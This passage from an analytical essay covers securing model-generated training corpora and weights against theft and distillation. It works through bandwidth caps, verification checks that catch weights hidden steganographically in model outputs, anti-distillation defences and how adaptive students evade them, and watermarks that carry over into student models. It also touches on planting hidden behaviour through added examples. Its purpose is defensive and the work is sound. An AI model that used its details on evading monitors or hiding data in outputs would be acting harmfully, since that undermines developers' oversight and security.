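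The corpus goes first to the wider development network, which also runs code that hasn't passed full human review, including experiments that AI models write. The corpus therefore needs its own encrypted store, which only approved training jobs can decrypt and which the experiments can't reach.

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels by how much access each gives to covered models and critical infrastructure. Higher levels bring closer monitoring and deeper vetting, including interviews with the candidate and referees at the top two. A researcher who handles only generated data could be placed at a low level, even if the data contains the protected model's best outputs. It would be safer to grade the datasets as well and vet the people who can read them accordingly.

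One way to grade a dataset is to train an open model on it and measure the improvement, especially in dangerous subjects. The training run by Muennighoff and colleagues took about seven GPU-hours, so this test needs little compute when the dataset is small. The result is only a lower bound on the dataset's value to a thief, who may have a better student model.

Releasing a corpus should require approval from two people. The draft already requires dual authorization for sensitive actions, especially those involving covered models or their encryption keys, and suggests splitting cryptographic secrets so that neither person can act alone. Each organisation chooses which actions require dual authorization, so a developer could include every export of a corpus and every later request to use it for a new purpose.

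Logs are harder to use for training data than for weights. A training job legitimately reads the whole corpus, sometimes several times, so high-volume reading isn't suspicious in itself. The log has to link each read to an approved job and record which machines received the data.

After training, the developer can delete the outside copy and keep the original in the enclave. If the developer later needs the trillion-token corpus to train another student model, exporting the compressed version again takes four days at 100 GB a day. Giving each dataset its own encryption key makes deletion more reliable, because destroying the key also makes forgotten backups unreadable. Destroying the key does not affect samples that somebody has already decrypted, or what the student model has already learned.

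### A separate budget for each purpose

Thiergart and colleagues recommend "bandwidth accounting and monitoring" alongside the cap but give no details. A simple version would give each kind of traffic its own byte allowance and its own device to enforce it, so that an intruder couldn't use the allowance for training data to send something else.

Suppose an enclave's everyday traffic, such as measurements and answers to staff, needs 10 GB a day. The developer also wants to export the trillion-token corpus, compressed to 400 GB, over ten days. A single cap for both would have to be 50 GB a day. If the developer keeps the cap at that level, 2 TB of weights can leave in 40 days.

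The alternative is to keep the everyday cap at 10 GB a day and send the corpus through a scheduled channel that closes after 400 GB. If r is the everyday cap and B is the total that the scheduled channel can carry, then by day t an intruder can have sent out at most r × t + B bytes. Copying weights of size W therefore takes at least

(W − B) / r days.

With these numbers, that is (2,000 − 400) / 10 = 160 days. The table assumes the worst case, in which an intruder starts just before an export and replaces all legitimate traffic with stolen weights. The last row uses NVIDIA's 83 GB of scientific reasoning data, compressed to about 8 GB.

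| Arrangement | Minimum time for 2 TB of weights | Minimum time for a 0.56 TB rounded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cap of 50 GB a day | 40 days | 11 days |
| 10 GB a day, plus one export of 400 GB | 160 days | 16 days |
| 10 GB a day, plus 400 GB every three months | 120 days | 16 days |
| 10 GB a day, plus one export of 8 GB | 199 days | 55 days |

The separate channel helps a lot when the export is much smaller than the weights, but much less when an intruder can shrink the weights to nearly the size of the export by rounding them. Repeated exports add up, so the developer should keep a running total of the data exported for as long as the weights are worth stealing, instead of approving each export in isolation.

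The developer can also check a scheduled channel more strictly than everyday traffic. Nobody is waiting for a particular document in a corpus, so the developer can hold the data for a day while other machines examine it. The US government controls that the draft builds on recommend gateways that check whether traffic follows a strict format. For training data, the gateway could accept only records with a fixed set of fields, each with a maximum length, and reject attachments, comments and anything else the training program doesn't need.

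The last step is approval of each dataset. Two people could sign a short description of its purpose, the prompts and model used to generate it, the number of records and the maximum size. The channel would then open for that dataset alone. Digitally signing the dataset inside the enclave would let the training cluster detect later changes, such as examples added to plant a hidden behaviour in the student model.

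Approvers can't read much of what they sign for. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about six working weeks to read the traces that Muennighoff and colleagues used, and over a century to read DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Approvers should mainly check whether the export makes sense and who is answerable for it, and software should check the contents.

### Checking that the model wrote the data

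An intruder who controls the machines that run a model could hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking text, so filters for strange text are a weak defence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing instead whether the model would have produced the text.

The test relies on how software draws each token from the model's probabilities. The software uses pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so a second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should draw the same token. In practice, small differences in hardware and arithmetic occasionally change the choice. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each choice is given these harmless differences. A token that is very unlikely given the seed is a sign that someone has interfered or the software has a bug.

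With the check in place on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the information an intruder could send without being caught was under 0.5% of the traffic, which makes covert theft at least 200 times slower. In the paper's example, a 1 TB model sends out 1 TB of text a day, so its weights could leave in about a day without the check but would take over 200 days with it.

At the same percentage, the trillion-token corpus, which is 4 TB of plain text, could hide at most 20 GB of weights, or 1% of the 2 TB model. At 400 GB a day, covertly stealing the model would take at least 1,000 days instead of 5, or at least 280 days for the rounded copy. A check of this kind could therefore keep a cap effective when the size assumption fails, provided that nothing leaves the enclave unchecked.

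That projection goes well beyond the experiments, which covered models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. A model with trillions of parameters runs across many chips, and its outputs may vary more from run to run even without tampering, which would leave more room to hide data in them. The false alarm rate is also unclear, because the paper gives it as under 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another. The uncertainty matters less for a training corpus than for a chatbot, since a developer can discard 1% of a corpus's documents without much loss.

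Rinberg and colleagues describe the additional computing needed for checking as minimal. The checking machine can process a finished document in parallel, which they say is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing it one token at a time. In the running example, about 3,800 GPUs write the corpus in ten days, so checking every token in the same period might take another 380 to 1,300. That is still a substantial number, but a developer could check only a random sample and accept a weaker guarantee. Cryptographic proofs would give more certainty, but for models of the Llama 2 generation they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 100 seconds each, a trillion tokens would need about three million years of computing.

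The checking machines need a copy of the weights, so they have to be inside the enclave. They must run on hardware and software the intruder doesn't control, and they also need a record of the prompts and seeds. If another program filters or edits the text after the model writes it, the developer has to make that step repeatable and check it too.

None of this protects the corpus itself. A set of brilliant solutions passes the test because the model really did write them. An intruder who can choose the prompts could have the model write exactly the data a rival would want, and that data would pass too. Whoever approves a dataset therefore needs to review its prompts at least as carefully as its text.

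### Making outputs less useful for training

Companies that sell access to their models have tried to reduce what a student model can learn from the answers, mostly by hiding the original model's reasoning. The distillation campaigns of 2026 gave them a strong reason to try.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports the best results so far. The company announced in October that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result in terms of extracted reasoning tokens, whose number is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

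Customers normally see a summary of the model's reasoning, and much of the defence consists of blocking ways to obtain the original. On several of its models, Anthropic no longer lets new programming accounts edit the conversation around a block of Claude's reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to all programming accounts. Developers have had to change some legitimate programs that made such edits.

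许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning, and that it wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits and are charged for blocked requests. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

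Anthropic calls its evidence early, and the figure covers only the extraction it can detect. It is also a count of tokens, a poor guide to how much a student learns. A distiller who used to collect 4.3 billion reasoning tokens, the size of DeepSeek's distillation set, would still get 43 to 430 million, which is 9 to 90 times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used. Distillers can also move to a model with weaker defences, as 许 notes.

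Summaries are still good training data. In Anthropic's tests, a student trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Reinforcement learning may close even that gap. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in tests with an open model, summaries leaked enough information to teach reasoning as well as full traces did. In OpenAI's experiment with defensive security tasks, however, full traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning, at least with a large token budget.

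Another approach leaves the reasoning visible but alters it. One early method, Antidistillation Sampling, uses a small stand-in for the thief's student to estimate which tokens would teach it most. It then lowers the teacher's logits for those tokens, so the teacher picks other plausible ones. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) has a model write good reasoning and then degrade it in a second step. Two capable students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did worse when they trained on the result. Asking the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning from the start still left the student within 3% of its normal accuracy.

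Altered reasoning can be unpleasant to read. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives cases where the final answer was right but the reasoning had turned into meaningless tokens or a mixture of languages. Both customers and distillers would notice this. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman and Choraria (2026) point out that a distiller can detect such traces statistically and discard them. They instead delete a few key steps whose content appears elsewhere in the reasoning, so that the rest still reads normally. This consistently hindered student models in their tests, which used teachers of 7 and 12 billion parameters and students of up to 3 billion.

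I would expect these defences to look best against a distiller who doesn't react to them, and the evidence supports that.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares ordinary students with students that adapt to the defence. At settings that kept the teacher's accuracy at about 80%, the adaptive student beat the ordinary one by 11.9 percentage points under Antidistillation Sampling and by 7.7 under another method. Some changes to the teacher's output are more durable. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), the teacher's reasoning varied in style, and students trained on it did badly at school mathematics even when a paraphrasing program had first reworded the text.

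A developer can't use any of these methods on its internal data. Anthropic notes that leading companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and those student models need the same reasoning that a thief would want. If the developer exported only summaries, its own student might lose the 8.6 points that separated the two students in Anthropic's test. Altering the reasoning would sabotage its own training run. For data that must remain useful for training, the remaining options are to control access and to trace leaked copies.

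### Watermarks that survive in a student

A text watermark is a slight statistical bias in a model's choice of words. A secret key determines which tokens are favoured at each position, and the model picks those tokens a little more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a student model trained on the text picks up the same bias.

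The idea comes from image recognition. According to *Watermark Basins* (2026), researchers showed in 2020 that invisible marks in pictures leave a trace in a model trained on those pictures, even when only 1% of them are marked. Others extended the method to language models in 2024.

In a simplified version of the test, the key favours half of all tokens, so a student that never saw the marked text should choose favoured tokens about 50% of the time. Over n independent predictions, the standard deviation of that share is about 0.5 / √n, or half a percentage point for 10,000 predictions. If a suspect model chooses favoured tokens in 52% of 10,000 predictions, it is four standard deviations above 50%, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

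For internal data, the most useful finding is that watermarking does not seem to hurt the student's performance. In *TextSeal* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 64.5% on school mathematics problems gained 10 to 15 points from distillation, and watermarked traces worked about as well as unmarked ones. To test for the watermark, the experimenters fed the training traces back to the student and recorded the next token it ranked most likely at each position. They ignored tokens that the student could have copied from its context.

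A developer could give each exported dataset its own watermark key, so that a mark in a rival's model would show which dataset had leaked. Public outputs may carry marks too. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to machine-readable marks in models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026, under a code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The developer should keep the dataset keys separate from the key for its public service, because if internal data carried the same mark as customers' answers, nobody could tell a stolen corpus from ordinary distillation. The machines that verify outputs would also need the keys, since a watermark changes which tokens the model picks.

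Scores can carry a mark, just as text can. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student model that received only scores still acquired a detectable pattern in its answers and in how it solved problems. The pattern survived further training, although a deliberate attempt to remove it weakened it.

A watermark can help detect a theft but can't prevent one, and detection requires some access to the suspect model. The test in *TextSeal* requires the suspect model's predictions on particular traces, which a company that keeps its model private won't provide. *Watermark Basins* describes a method that needs only the model's answers, but it won't work against a state laboratory or criminal group that never lets outsiders query its model. Watermarks are most useful against companies that sell their models and could face a lawsuit or sanctions.

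### How the law treats outputs and weights

Governments have regulated weights more directly than outputs. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The rule controlled weights, so it did not cover a corpus written by such a model. It also did not cover most students that could train on the corpus. The 8-billion-parameter student in the running example takes 4.8 × 10²² operations to train, about one two-thousandth of the threshold.

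American policy in 2026 has concentrated on how distillers get access. Sokhansanj describes an April memorandum in which the White House warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions. The memorandum addresses unauthorised campaigns, and the White House has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

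Existing law gives a company little ownership of the answers it sells. Sokhansanj argues that copyright doesn't cover these answers, because an AI system can't be an author, and that distillation doesn't copy a patented method. Trade secret law requires a company to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, which is hard to claim for answers that anyone with an account can buy.

An internal corpus has a much stronger trade secret claim. Sokhansanj says the trade secret argument would be different for full private reasoning, agent records or the probabilities of individual tokens. An internal corpus may contain all of these. The encryption, access lists and logs that protect it would also be evidence of reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

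The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also applies more clearly to a break-in than to distillation. An intruder who copies a corpus from a private server has entered a system without permission, whereas a distiller often uses an ordinary account. The law is less help against employees, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't break it merely by misusing information they were allowed to see. A developer that lets its whole research staff read a corpus may therefore have to rely on trade secret law and contracts if an employee takes it.

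*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a working draft of a proposed internet standard, argues that protection should extend beyond weight files to detailed outputs and a model's internal data, because these can also be valuable. The draft expires in March 2027, and nobody has to follow it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in that total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning.

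Counting the teacher's operations makes little difference for a small student. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter teacher needs 1.4 × 10²³ operations to write a trillion tokens. That is about three times what the 8-billion-parameter student needs for training, but the two together are less than 2% of the threshold. Larger projects could come closer. A teacher that uses 200 billion parameters for each token would need 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to write eight trillion tokens, about a third of the threshold. The same teacher would add only about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to the total by writing a dataset as small as the one Muennighoff and colleagues used.
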